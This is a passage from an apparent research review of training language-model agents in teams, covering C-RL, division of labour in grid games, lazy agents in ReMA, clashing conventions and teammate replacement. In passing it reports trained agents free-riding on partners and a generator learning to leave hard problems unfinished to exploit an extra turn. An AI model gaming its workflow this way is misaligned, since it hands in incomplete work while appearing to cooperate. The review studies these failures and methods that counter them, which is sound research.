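| AssayBench | 334 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 10.9 (7.8–14.4) |
| ChemBench | 500 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 (72.8–80.2) |
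| CulturalBench-Hard | 613 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 87.3 (84.7–89.9) |
| MMLU-ProX | 500 | 85.6 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 87.4 (84.4–90.2) |
| Average | | 59.2 | 60.3 | 61.0 | 64.6 (62.8–66.3) |

The averages have margins of error of about 1.8 points. In debate, C-RL averaged 61.4% (59.6–63.2), and the better solo-trained model's 60.3% lies inside that interval, so the result is weak evidence that training inside the team helps. In the other two workflows, the gap is larger than the sampling error. In LLM-Blender, for example, C-RL averaged 62.0% (60.2–63.8), against 58.8% for the better solo-trained model.

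Results on single tasks are much noisier. C-RL's interval excludes the better solo-trained score in only 2 of the 24 combinations. The largest gain over the untrained member is 13.1 points, on GPQA-Diamond in debate, but the gain there over solo training with DAPO is 2 points, or two questions out of 99.

The consistency of the results is more persuasive. C-RL had the best score in 21 of the 24 combinations, tied for best in another, and beat both solo-trained models in 22. The 24 combinations are not independent tests, because the three workflows share the same questions and solo-trained models. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs. Feng and colleagues chose the final version of each C-RL model by its score on 16 development questions, each answered once, so one lucky answer could raise a version's score by 6 points.

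### When solo training lowers the team's score

On MMLU-ProX, solo training with DAPO raised the model's own score by 6.2 points, from 75.8% to 82.0%, but lowered the SLM-MUX team's score by 3.6 points, from 85.6% to 82.0%. GRPO raised the model's own score by 2.6 points and lowered the team's by 2.6. C-RL raised the model's own score by 5.2 points and the team's by 1.8.

The way SLM-MUX chooses an answer suggests a possible cause. Suppose the untrained member answers B, C and B to a hard question, while Kimi K3 gives the correct answer, A, all three times. Kimi K3 is more consistent, so the team answers A. If solo training makes the member answer B every time, the two models tie, and the team can switch to B if the member has the better validation score. Training would then have made the member more consistent on this question but no more accurate.

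*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that training models only on whether their answers are right makes them overconfident in wrong ones. C-RL gives no reward when a confident mistake misleads the team, so it should discourage such mistakes. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation. To do so, they would need to compare how often each model repeats a wrong answer.

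Losses of this kind were rare on the tasks used for training. The two solo-trained models lowered the team's score in 5 of 48 comparisons, and only the two drops on MMLU-ProX exceeded 2 points. Even the larger drop was 18 of 500 questions, so sampling error could explain much of it. Imitating successful team runs was riskier. It raised the model's own average by 4.0 points, about as much as solo training did, but lowered the SLM-MUX team's average score.

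### New questions, workflows and teammates

Feng and colleagues tested whether the gains carry over to two new datasets, using models trained on TheoremQA and SMDD-Bench in LLM-Blender, without further training. On APEX-Shortlist (40 olympiad problems), C-RL raised the team's score by 7.5 points compared with using the untrained member, while solo training lowered it by 20 points with GRPO and 25 with DAPO. On BixBench (103 computational biology questions), C-RL raised the score by 4.8 points and solo training with DAPO left it unchanged.

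The test sets are too small to measure the benefit of C-RL well, since its gains amount to three olympiad problems and five biology questions. Solo training's losses of eight and ten olympiad problems are harder to attribute to chance. Feng and colleagues suggest that solo training had taught the model to solve problems by itself, which fails when the problems are too hard for it.

They also moved models trained in LLM-Blender to two new workflows. Mixture-of-Agents passes answers through several rounds of models before one combines them, and Heterogeneous Swarms searches for a good arrangement of roles and model weights. On KernelBench, C-RL raised the team's score by 9.6 points in Mixture-of-Agents and 6.3 in Heterogeneous Swarms. Solo training lowered the score in Heterogeneous Swarms, by 2.9 points with GRPO and 5.2 with DAPO. On AssayBench, C-RL raised the score by 2.1 points in Heterogeneous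 Swarms. In Mixture-of-Agents, it improved on the untrained member but trailed solo training with GRPO, scoring 6.8% against 7.6%.

Feng and colleagues also replaced the teammates and trained the member again with the new ones. With GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 as frozen teammates, C-RL raised the LLM-Blender team's score from 17.4% to 25.4% on KernelBench and from 4.4% to 5.5% on AssayBench. The better solo-trained model brought the team to 22.3% on KernelBench, and both solo-trained models lowered its score on AssayBench. A model with 27 billion parameters can therefore learn to help a team of much stronger models. Because the member was retrained, the result shows that the training method works with other teammates, but it doesn't show that a member trained with one team can join another.

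The method can use closed models as teammates because it needs only their outputs and the team's final score. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) relies on the same property to train a small model that writes advice for a frozen one. It then attaches the advisor to frontier models without retraining, the kind of partner change that Feng and colleagues left out.

### Teamwork or better answers

C-RL raised the model's score when it worked alone by an average of 5.3 points, even though the reward never depended directly on the model's own answer. A team with a more accurate member will usually do better, whether or not that member has learned any teamwork. In debate, this could explain C-RL's whole lead over solo training, because its debaters were about 2 points more accurate alone than the solo-trained models, while their team was only 1.1 points more accurate.

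In SLM-MUX, C-RL and solo training both raised the model's own score by roughly 4 points, but the team gained 5.4 points from C-RL and less than 2 from solo training. The model's average accuracy therefore can't explain the difference. The models in SLM-MUX never receive each other's answers, so the extra gain can't come from clearer explanations or better use of another model's work. C-RL may have made the model more consistent when right than when wrong, or accurate on different questions, particularly those its teammates miss.

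The clearest case of a team improving without a better solo model is on KernelBench. C-RL changed the model's solo score by about 1 point or less in every workflow, while the team gained 3.9, 3.9 and 8.9 points. The model that gained 9.6 points in Mixture-of-Agents scored slightly lower alone than the untrained one (9.7% against 10.3%). It may have learned to improve a teammate's code, which answering alone does not test. With 125 test items, though, a gain of 4 points is within the noise.

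Part of the model's improvement when working alone may come from shorter reasoning. Before C-RL, it scored 68.7% alone on GPQA-Diamond, while Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reports 87.8% and NVIDIA (2026) measured 86.0% with up to 81,920 tokens per answer. Feng and colleagues allowed only 15,000 tokens per response in training. After C-RL in LLM-Blender, the model scored 88.9%, close to the published figures. In one chemistry example, its answer shrank from 34,350 characters to 4,059. Much of the 20-point gain on this test could therefore come from learning to finish within a limit, which solo training can also teach. The scores can't be compared exactly because the test questions and settings differed.

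In the logs from before training, 4.7% of items were ones that the member could solve alone but the LLM-Blender team got wrong. C-RL reduced this share to 4.0%, and in debate it fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. Feng and colleagues interpret this to mean that the team kept the member's correct answers more often. But the LLM-Blender team also corrected the member's mistakes on fewer items, 11.3% instead of 13.7%, as one would expect when a more accurate member makes fewer mistakes. In the two chemistry examples that Feng and colleagues describe in detail, the trained member simply switches from a wrong option to the right one.

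A second experiment shows that training can improve teamwork with little effect on solo skill. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one model different parts of a table of ratings and had them choose the best option together. Their method, CoSIR, rewards a message by how much it helps the others identify that option. On seven unfamiliar team tasks, three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters gained an average of 3.5 to 4.6 points. Their scores on three general tests, which each model took alone, changed by no more than 0.8 points.

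C-RL, which rewards only the team's final result, added just 0.2 to 1.6 points in the same experiment. A crude reward like this seems to work better when the teammates are strong and the task resembles what the model will later face. The transfer Feng and colleagues found probably reflects both better answers and some teamwork, in proportions that depend on the workflow. They could have separated the two by reporting how the trained models scored on the new datasets when working alone.

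### What training every member would add

C-RL shows what one member can gain by adapting to fixed teammates. It doesn't show whether the teammates would learn to use that member better if they were trained too, or whether the group would develop conventions. For example, if the fuser learned which of the member's answers to rely on, the team might avoid some of the errors that remain after C-RL.

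Unfreezing the other three models would also give them more training, as it did in the search team of Hong and colleagues. A better control would train each of the four models separately by C-RL, with the other three frozen in their original state, and then combine the four trained models. This team's score could be compared with that of four models trained together, with the same number of updates per model. Both teams would have been trained in every role, but only the models trained together would have adapted to partners that were also learning.

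Such an experiment would need smaller teammates, because updating a 2.8-trillion-parameter model is expensive and outsiders cannot update the closed models. The nearest large example is *Avalon-M1*, in which Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained all the members of teams of up to nine agents on one shared reward, with a single 120-billion-parameter model playing every role. They did not have the computing budget for a matched run with a single agent, and they did not train one member among frozen copies, so the value of letting all members learn at once remains unmeasured at that scale.

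## Division of labour among agents that start identical

In most of the teams described so far, the designer decided who would plan, solve or check. Agents that start with the same weights and instructions could also divide the work themselves, if the team earns more reward that way. This happens in at least one game. But training can also leave one agent with most of the work, and agents can become different without the team getting better.

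### Cleaners and eaters

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) trained small models to play cooperative grid games. In one game, Cleanup, seven agents with no assigned roles share an orchard and a river. Dirt builds up in the river, and apples grow back only while the river is fairly clean. The team's reward is the number of apples eaten in 150 steps, so at least one agent has to clean even though cleaning earns nothing directly.

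The seven agents share one frozen base model, and each has its own small adapter. Mao and Perrault trained the adapters with a version of MAGRPO, using groups of four games. The agents all receive the same advantage, but each adapter learns only from its own agent's decisions.

The models could not play by choosing single moves. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model fired its cleaning beam in 95.8% of its decisions, often while facing away from the dirt, and training on single moves raised this to 98.4%. Mao and Perrault therefore gave the agents a menu of short tasks, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt, which ordinary code turned into moves. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the tasks from the game's source code. A program then used random play to identify the situations in which each task was bound to fail, so that the menu could hide it in those situations.

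With the menu and the separate adapters, the team went from no apples to about 93. In the run that Mao and Perrault examined in detail, three agents ate 57 to 60 apples each, three ate none and cleaned the river, and one hardly moved. (These counts add up to about 175 apples, almost twice the average score, so they probably come from a different set of games.)

The random seed determines which agent takes which role. It sets the adapters' starting values, the opening state of each game, the tasks the agents sample and the order of the updates. Suppose agent 4 happens to clean more than usual in one of the four games, and that game yields the most apples. Training then makes agent 4 more likely to clean, which gives the others more apples to eat and less reason to clean. Because each agent has its own weights, a small chance difference like this can grow into a role.

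The next table gives the average score and standard deviation across five seeds. Overcooked and Commons Harvest are the other two games.

| Base model | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (soups) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.9 ± 13.2 | 6.2 ± 0.8 | 85.4 ± 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 105.7 ± 50.7 | 7.3 ± 1.1 | 97.8 ± 6.8 |
| gemma-4-E4B | 60.3 ± 39.4 | 7.1 ± 1.2 | 99.8 ± 15.8 |
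| gemma-4-E2B | 68.6 ± 41.6 | 6.6 ± 0.8 | 115.5 ± 12.0 |

For three of the four models, Cleanup scores vary widely between seeds. This could be because some teams never find a good division of labour, but each seed also draws a different set of tasks, which could cause much of the variation. Mao and Perrault checked which agent took which role on only one seed. The results from the five seeds therefore show that training usually produces a team that can play, but not whether the agents usually split into cleaners and eaters.

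### What separate adapters contribute

Mao and Perrault also removed parts of the method, using one training run of Qwen3-4B for each version.

| Version | Cleanup | Overcooked | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with menu | 0.0 | 0.2 | 76.6 |
| One shared adapter, with menu | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90.4 |
| Separate adapters, no menu (agents write out each task) | 59.7 | 0.0 | 91.7 |
| Separate adapters, with menu | 93.3 | 6.8 | 95.7 |

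The shared adapter nearly matches the separate ones on Commons Harvest, where every agent can behave alike, and fails completely on Cleanup. During training, its Cleanup score sometimes jumped to about 55 and then fell back. Mao and Perrault argue that this happens because a single adapter can learn to clean or to eat but can't hold both roles at once.

That is probably a failure of learning, not a limit of shared weights. One policy could have every agent clean when the river is dirty and eat when it isn't. It could also assign roles by the agent's number, which appears in the example prompt. In the version without a menu, all seven agents ate and the biggest eater changed from game to game, yet the team still collected about 60 apples, so a team can do fairly well without fixed roles. Fixed roles can therefore account for at most 34 of the full method's 93 apples, and some of those 34 must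 come from the menu hiding useless actions.

The experiment did not include a team of separately trained agents. An agent trained alone on Cleanup would have to learn both jobs, and seven copies of it might do well by switching between the two jobs.

Separate adapters matter less when the prompts already assign different jobs. Park, Cho and Lee found that giving the searcher and generator in DAC separate adapters added only 1.4 points on Qwen3-8B. In *NeuroMAS*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed role prompts from a reasoning team. Each agent has its own adapter and is given only its position in a layered network and the format of its messages. The trained network outscored trained single models, and extra adapter weights alone did not explain the lead. Large networks sometimes failed when trained from scratch but improved when grown from smaller trained ones. The higher scores don't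 show that the agents took on different roles, since similar agents can also correct one another.

### The cook who waits

In Overcooked, two cooks must put three onions in a pot, cook the soup, plate it and deliver it. In a layout where each cook can reach everything needed, the trained pair delivered 6.8 soups per game without ever passing an item across the counter. One cook spent 69% of its choices loading onions and also handled the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. Mao and Perrault conclude that one agent had learned to run the whole task while its partner idled.

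The paper's test of each cook alone suggests that this goes too far. The two cooks delivered 4 and 2 soups, but if the second had contributed nothing to the pair, the first should have delivered nearly 6.8 by itself. The 72% is also a share of choices, not time, so if waiting takes less time than fetching an onion, the second cook was busy for more of the game than the figure implies.

In another layout, neither cook can make a soup without ingredients from the other side. There the untrained pair delivered no soups and the trained pair delivered 7.6. The same training method therefore produced cooperation when the layout required it.

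Idle agents can be part of a good strategy. In Commons Harvest, a patch of apples dies once the agents eat its last apple. Seven untrained agents destroyed all six patches by about step 200 of 400. In the trained team, roughly two agents harvested while the others waited, and about 2.5 patches survived to the end. The team's total rose from 77 apples to 98.

### Copies trained on different data

An earlier method makes copies of a model diverge by giving each its own training data. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), Subramaniam, Du and colleagues had three *generators* answer a question and three *critics* revise the answers after reading a summary of them. The majority answer was treated as correct, so the method needed no answer key. Each generator then learned to imitate its own first answers that matched the majority. Each critic learned from its own debates that ended with the majority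 answer, including some in which the first answer had been wrong.

The table gives accuracy on 500 problems from the three easier levels of MATH after one round of training. Each score has a standard error of 1 to 2 points.

| Base model | Untrained debate | Copies of one fine-tuned model | Separate generators, no critics | Separate generators and critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
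| Mistral 7B | 18.2 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The full method scored 2 to 5 points higher than copies of a single fine-tuned model. The designer had assigned the roles of generator and critic, so only the differences among the three generators and among the three critics arose without assignment. Generators trained separately, without critics, did no better than copies of one model, so the gain may come mostly from practice at criticism.

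Separate training had a larger advantage over multiple rounds of training. After five rounds, Phi-3 had risen from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%, while a single model trained repeatedly peaked after the first round and then declined.

Subramaniam and colleagues measured diversity in several ways. The main measure is how improbable one critic's response is under another critic, $-\log \pi_i(y_j\mid x)$, where $\pi_i(y_j\mid x)$ is the probability that critic $i$ gives to critic $j$'s response $y_j$ for input $x$. This measure rose over the rounds with separate training. A second measure, the dissimilarity of the responses' embeddings (numerical summaries of a text), stayed about level with separate training and dropped sharply for the single model.

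Accuracy and diversity rose together, but almost anything that grows during training would correlate with accuracy in the same way. Two tests that added variety in simpler ways are more informative. Sampling more randomly from the single fine-tuned model gave lower accuracy than separate training. Giving each copy of Llama-3 an identity number and a short job description gave 50.8% accuracy, no better than the 51.6% from ordinary debate.

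### CORY's exchange of roles

*Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, October 2024) introduces CORY, a method that trains two copies of a model and deliberately keeps them from specialising in fixed roles. The *pioneer* answers a question, and the *observer* answers it after seeing the pioneer's attempt. Both receive the sum of the two answers' rewards, and they swap roles at regular intervals. Without the swaps, the observer could come to depend on seeing a draft answer in its prompt. The aim is a better single model, so either copy works alone after training.

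On a task of completing film reviews in a positive tone, two copies of GPT-2 Large trained this way ended with almost identical scores. They earned about as much reward as a model trained alone but drifted less than half as far from the original model, which matters because a model that drifts too far can start to produce unnatural text. When the roles stayed fixed, both copies still earned high rewards but drifted much further, the pioneer more than the observer. The different roles were enough to make identical copies differ, but the difference brought no benefit here. A model with twice as many parameters, trained alone, also drifted, so CORY's advantage does not come just from training two sets of weights.

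### Lazy agents in a reasoning team

Reasoning teams can also suffer from free-riding, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. They studied ReMA, an earlier method in which a *meta-thinking* agent plans and a *reasoning* agent carries out the steps. The two agents have different prompts but share one set of weights. In one example, they must count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent overlooks the second E and gets 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent first writes nothing, then copies 2,520 as the final answer.

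To measure how much a message matters, Zhang and colleagues block the model's attention to it and see how far the predictions for the next message change:

$$I(s_t)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid h\ \text{without}\ s_t)\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the message, $h$ is the conversation so far, including $s_t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the gap between two probability distributions. A blank message has almost no influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but during ReMA's training the reasoning agent's influence fell towards zero and the meta-thinking agent's grew. After about 150 steps, the 7-billion-parameter team's reward collapsed to zero.

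The effect on accuracy is less clear. ReMA scored 74.4% on 500 mathematics problems, three problems fewer than the untrained team's 75.0%. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness to the training rule, which divides each turn's contribution to the weight update by the number of turns in the run. For successful runs with an advantage of +1, each turn contributes 1/2 in a two-turn run and 1/4 in a four-turn run. Early in training, runs with a lazy agent were shorter, so their successes counted for more per turn. Zhang and colleagues also say that short failures receive a milder penalty, but the same division implies the opposite, since with an advantage of −1 the contributions are −1/2 and −1/4. The rule therefore favours laziness only when lazy runs succeed often enough.

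The remedy, Dr. MAMR, stops dividing by the number of turns and adds a bonus for influential messages. The bonus is averaged over messages with similar meaning from different runs so that the exact wording matters less. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would reward messages that make no difference.) Dr. MAMR also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it if this makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

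| Base model | One solo-trained model | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

Dr. MAMR turned a loss to the solo-trained model into a lead of 2 to 4 points. At 14 billion parameters, more than half of the lead comes from the 2024 AIME and AMC23, where the lead is three problems on each test. Dr. MAMR was also first fine-tuned on examples of restarts that GPT-4o helped write, which may account for part of its lead. The comparison didn't include solo-trained models in both roles, so it can't separate the effect of working together from the effect of having more turns.

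Fixing the laziness clearly improved the team's scores. On four of the tests, the 7-billion-parameter team averaged 50.0%. Its average fell to 45.0% with the division by turns restored, 43.6% without the influence bonus and 47.2% without restarts. The solo-trained model averaged 46.2% on the same tests, so the team needed both the influence bonus and the removal of the division by turns to beat it.

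### Useful specialisation and mere difference

Influence is not the same as usefulness. The faulty formula for ELLIPSE had a great deal of influence, since it determined the final answer. Measures of how differently agents behave have a similar weakness. *Socialized Learning and Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) bases its index of role specialisation on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two agents' action frequencies $P$ and $Q$,

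$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

With base-2 logarithms, this measure is 0 if the two agents have identical action frequencies and 1 if they have no actions in common. A cook who does all the work and a partner who only waits would score 1, the same as two cooks who divide the work perfectly.

A role swap has the same weakness: the Plan-Path pair fell from 96% to 6% after one, yet a single shared policy had matched the pair's original score. A better test for agents with the same instructions is to fill every place with copies of one member. If $v(A,B)$ is the score of a team made up of $A$ and $B$, the value of their difference is

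$$v(A,B)-\max\{v(A,A),\,v(B,B)\}.$$

Suppose a pair made up of agents $A$ and $B$ scores 60. If two copies of $A$ also score 60, the difference between the agents adds nothing, however large it looks. If two copies of $A$ score 45 and two copies of $B$ score 40, the difference adds 15 points over the better pair of copies. This comparison can overstate the gain because $A$ never trained with a copy of itself, so the experiment should also include a team trained with shared weights from the start. In Cleanup, Mao and Perrault tested a shared-weights team, but not seven copies of an eater or seven copies of a cleaner.

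For roles given in prompts, the equivalent test is to remove or shuffle them. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), removing the role instructions raised the share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer from at most 12% to at least 85%. Some of that increase must come from the new prompt, which also asked every agent for its current best answer. The roles had made the agents behave differently but had not improved the first answer. *ExRole* (2026) derives roles from records of a team's earlier runs and compares them with random roles and with the same roles shuffled among the agents. The derived roles did better on two sets of questions that take several searches to answer, so on those questions it mattered which agent had which role.

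In the 120-billion-parameter team of Zarov and colleagues, the agents share weights and differ only in what they read, yet they take on different roles. One agent acts as chief executive, decides which specialists to hire and writes their job descriptions. The reward penalises hiring too few agents, so the size of the team is only partly the model's choice. In software projects, training shifted hiring away from builders, whose share fell by 26 percentage points, and towards lead engineers and checkers. Besides supervising, the lead engineers made twice as many production tool calls as the other specialists, and spent 6.5% of their calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists.

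On two of the three software benchmarks, a team with up to eight hires scored below one agent working alone (41.6% against 48.3% on Terminal-Bench, for example), and on the third it was only 0.6 points ahead. On JobBench, a benchmark of professional work, the team scored 37.0% and the lone agent 21.4%. Eight independent agents, with a ninth call to choose among their answers, scored 25.2%, so dividing the work helped there. Across 14 benchmarks, though, the team beat the independent agents by less than a point on average. On the 12 for which Zarov and colleagues compared speed, it finished in just over half the time.

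## Replacing teammates after training

In Cleanup, the random seed determined which of Mao and Perrault's agents cleaned the river and which ate the apples. A team assembled from several training runs could therefore have seven agents that eat apples. Other co-trained teams may have the same weakness if their members rely on what particular partners do. Developers replace models often enough for this to matter.

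Researchers know the problem well from games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited supply of hints. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs that learned the two-player game from scratch with copies of themselves scored about 24. Hu and colleagues showed in 2020 that such programs do far worse with unfamiliar partners, including those trained by the same method in separate runs.

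### How two good codes clash

A small game called Cat & Dog, which Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) use in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, shows why. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can signal for free by turning a light on or leaving it off. She can also pay 5 points to remove a wall, so that Bob sees the animal himself. (Either player can instead end the game for a reward of 1 point or less.)

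Alice and Bob can earn 10 points every time with either code, "on means cat" or "on means dog". Early in training, both act almost at random. If Alice happens to turn the light on slightly more often for cats, Bob earns more by guessing "cat" when it is on, which gives Alice a reason to turn it on for cats even more often. Chance therefore determines which code the pair soon settles on.

If an Alice from a run that settled on "on means cat" plays with a Bob from a run that settled on the opposite, Bob guesses wrong every time and the pair scores −10. If half of all runs settle on each code, pairs drawn at random from different runs average 0, although every original pair scores 10.

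Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability $q$ that Bob shares her code. Signalling then earns $10q-10(1-q)=20q-10$ points on average, which is more than the 5 points from removing the wall only if $q>0.75$. With a stranger, $q$ is 0.5, so she should remove the wall. But if Alice has trained with only one Bob, she has had no reason to learn this.

Language models can avoid this problem by using ordinary words such as "cat". Their conventions are more likely to concern things their messages don't specify, such as how far to trust a critique. For example, Zeng and colleagues' generator learned to leave hard problems unfinished because its workflow would give it another turn.

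### Training with a partner that misbehaves

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, prepare an agent for partners that depart from their usual behaviour. Ordinary joint training maximises the agent's expected reward $U_i(x_i,x_{-i})$, where $x_i$ is its own strategy and $x_{-i}$ is its partner's. Qu and colleagues replace this with

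$$U_i^{\tau}(x_i,x_{-i})=\inf_{p}\Big[U_i(x_i,p)+\frac{1}{\tau}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,x_{-i})\Big].$$

Here $p$ is an imagined strategy for the partner. The formula uses the $p$ that hurts the agent most, after accounting for a penalty on differences from the partner's actual strategy. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the penalty for any difference is so large that the formula reduces to the ordinary reward. A very large $\tau$ prepares the agent for the worst possible partner. In the training method, SRPO, a second model learns to play $p$, and the agent trains with this adversary instead of its partner.

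The new objective also discourages free-riding. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, but working reduces the worker's reward by 0.4. If the partner works 90% of the time, idling earns 0.9 on average and working always earns 0.6, so an ordinary learner idles. Under the formula, idling is worth 0.84 at $\tau=1$ but only 0.23 at $\tau=10$, because the adversary can make the partner stop working. The agent therefore does better by working at $\tau=10$. For two-player games of this type, Qu and colleagues prove that the largest possible difference in effort between the players shrinks towards zero as $\tau$ grows.

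Qu and colleagues first tested this with small neural networks in a simplified version of Overcooked where each move carries a penalty. Ordinary joint training always produced a pair in which one agent carried the onions and the other avoided moving. They trained 30 times with each method and paired the resulting agents with one another. Ordinary agents did badly whenever both members of a pair avoided moving. SRPO produced no agents that avoided moving, and its agents scored about as well with new partners as with the ones they had trained with. Swapping partners can fail even when agents have no private code, because both may have learned to leave the work to their partner.

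In the language-model experiment, which Qu and colleagues call preliminary and small-scale, two agents debate GSM8K questions for three rounds. The researchers trained four Qwen models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, once with ordinary joint training (each agent learning by PPO) and once with SRPO. They then paired models of different sizes trained with the same method. The table gives the percentage of questions for which both agents' final answers were correct.

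| Pair | Ordinary joint training | SRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 0.6B | 60.5 | 62.2 | +1.7 |
| 0.5B and 3B | 65.1 | 68.6 | +3.5 |
| 0.5B and 4B | 84.6 | 87.3 | +2.7 |
| 0.6B and 3B | 57.3 | 61.6 | +4.3 |
| 0.6B and 4B | 71.1 | 84.8 | +13.7 |
| 3B and 4B | 70.9 | 73.2 | +2.3 |

SRPO did better in all six pairs, by 4.7 points on average, though one pair accounts for nearly half of the total gain and the smallest differences are within the noise. The trained models also debated an untrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which often gives wrong answers. SRPO raised the trained model's own accuracy by 8.4 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 8.0 at 3 billion, but by only 2.7 and 1.6 points for the other two models.

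The two methods gave similar accuracy before the debate, so the gain comes from how the agents handle each other's answers. This doesn't show that ordinary training had created conventions, because SRPO may only have taught the models to copy more selectively. After ordinary training, the 0.5-billion-parameter model was right on 37.8% of questions when paired with Llama. When paired with the 4-billion-parameter model, it must have been right on at least 84.6%, since that score required both agents to be right. It had evidently adopted many of its partner's answers, which works well with a strong partner but badly with a weak one.

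Qu and colleagues also do not report how the same agents score with their original partners on the same measure. Without that comparison, the table cannot show how much either method loses when partners change, or whether the agents had learned a convention with their old partners. Each new partner is also a stronger or weaker model than the old one. The experiment did not measure free-riding in the debate, and the task as described does not penalize effort, so the paper's theorem about idle agents does not apply directly. Nor did the experiment include models trained alone, which might resist bad answers just as well.

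### Changing one member at a time

*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which share a lead author, present methods explicitly designed to allow teammates to be replaced. Both methods update the members of a team in turn and limit how far each update can change a member's outputs.

Updating agents in turn on the same batch of runs trains the later ones on outdated messages. Suppose three agents write into a shared conversation. After the trainer updates the first agent, the batch it uses to update the second still contains the first agent's old messages, but the second agent will now be reading new ones. When the trainer updates the third agent, the messages from both of the others are out of date.

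*TeamTR* proves how this mismatch accumulates. If each update changes an agent by at most $\delta$, measured by the same kind of divergence as in Qu and colleagues' formula, the guaranteed improvement in the team's reward is reduced by a penalty proportional to

$$n\sqrt{\delta}\ \text{ with fresh runs},\qquad \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\sqrt{\delta}\ \text{ with old runs},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. With fresh runs, each update pays only for its own change. With old runs, the second update also pays for the first, the third pays for the first two, and so on. The penalty is twice as large for three agents (6 against 3) and 4.5 times as large for eight (36 against 8). These are limits on what one can guarantee, so a team trained on old runs may do better than its bound.

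The measurements follow the theory closely. In teams of 1.7-billion-parameter models, the mismatch grew roughly with the square of team size when the trainer reused old runs, and in proportion to team size when it collected new runs after every update. As teams grew from two agents to eight, their score on 500 MATH problems fell from 82.1% to 58.7% with old runs and rose from 83.5% to 87.9% with new ones.

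SAT's algorithm collects runs once per round and corrects for the changes by giving some runs more weight than others. A later test in the TeamTR experiments suggests that such corrections are weak. On the 2024 AIME, a team trained with reweighted old runs scored 74.5%, compared with 71.1% for one with no correction and 88.1% for one with fresh runs. (SAT caps its weights, which makes them more stable but less exact.)

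Neither method guarantees that a team will keep its score immediately after a member is replaced. The guarantee covers only the updates that follow, and it requires the newcomer to start close to the member it replaces. In TeamTR, the newcomer first learns to imitate the old member's outputs on 500 sample conversations. This avoids the problem of conventions without solving it, because the newcomer adopts the habits its teammates already expect.

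### What the replacement tests measure

SAT's main replacement test starts with three co-trained Qwen3 models of 4 billion parameters each. Xie and colleagues replaced one or more of them and continued training. They also trained two of the new combinations from scratch. The score averages results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and a set of detective puzzles in which the model questions suspects.

| Change to the team | Replaced, then trained further (%) | Same mix trained from scratch (%) |
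|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | – |
| Two members become Qwen3-8B | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| All three become Qwen3-8B | 70.4 | not given |
| One member becomes Gemma-3-12B | 59.7 | not given |
| One member becomes Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| One member becomes Qwen3-0.6B | 51.9 | not given |

Swapping in two 8-billion-parameter models raised the score by 10.4 points, which the abstract of *SAT* reports as 10.4%. Most of this gain must come from the stronger models, since the same mix trained from scratch gained 10.0 points without any replacement. Similarly, swapping in the Llama model lowered the score by 0.6 points, but training that mix from scratch lowered it by 1.0, so the loss comes from the model rather than the replacement.

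The test therefore shows developers that upgrading a trained team can work as well as starting again. It provides little evidence about whether the remaining member had depended on its old partners' conventions, because further training gave it time to adapt and the table has no score from immediately after the swap. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text gives a different starting score, 55.2%, with the same gain of 10.4 points, and the text and the main results table attribute the same 2024 AIME scores to different teams.

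The TeamTR experiments do include a score from immediately after a model was replaced. Xie and colleagues trained a team of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 20 rounds, then replaced the smallest with Qwen3-8B and trained for 20 more. They added different kinds of preparation one at a time. The table gives results on the 2024 AIME.

| Preparation of the newcomer | Immediate drop (points) | Accuracy after further training (%) |
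|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 58.2 |
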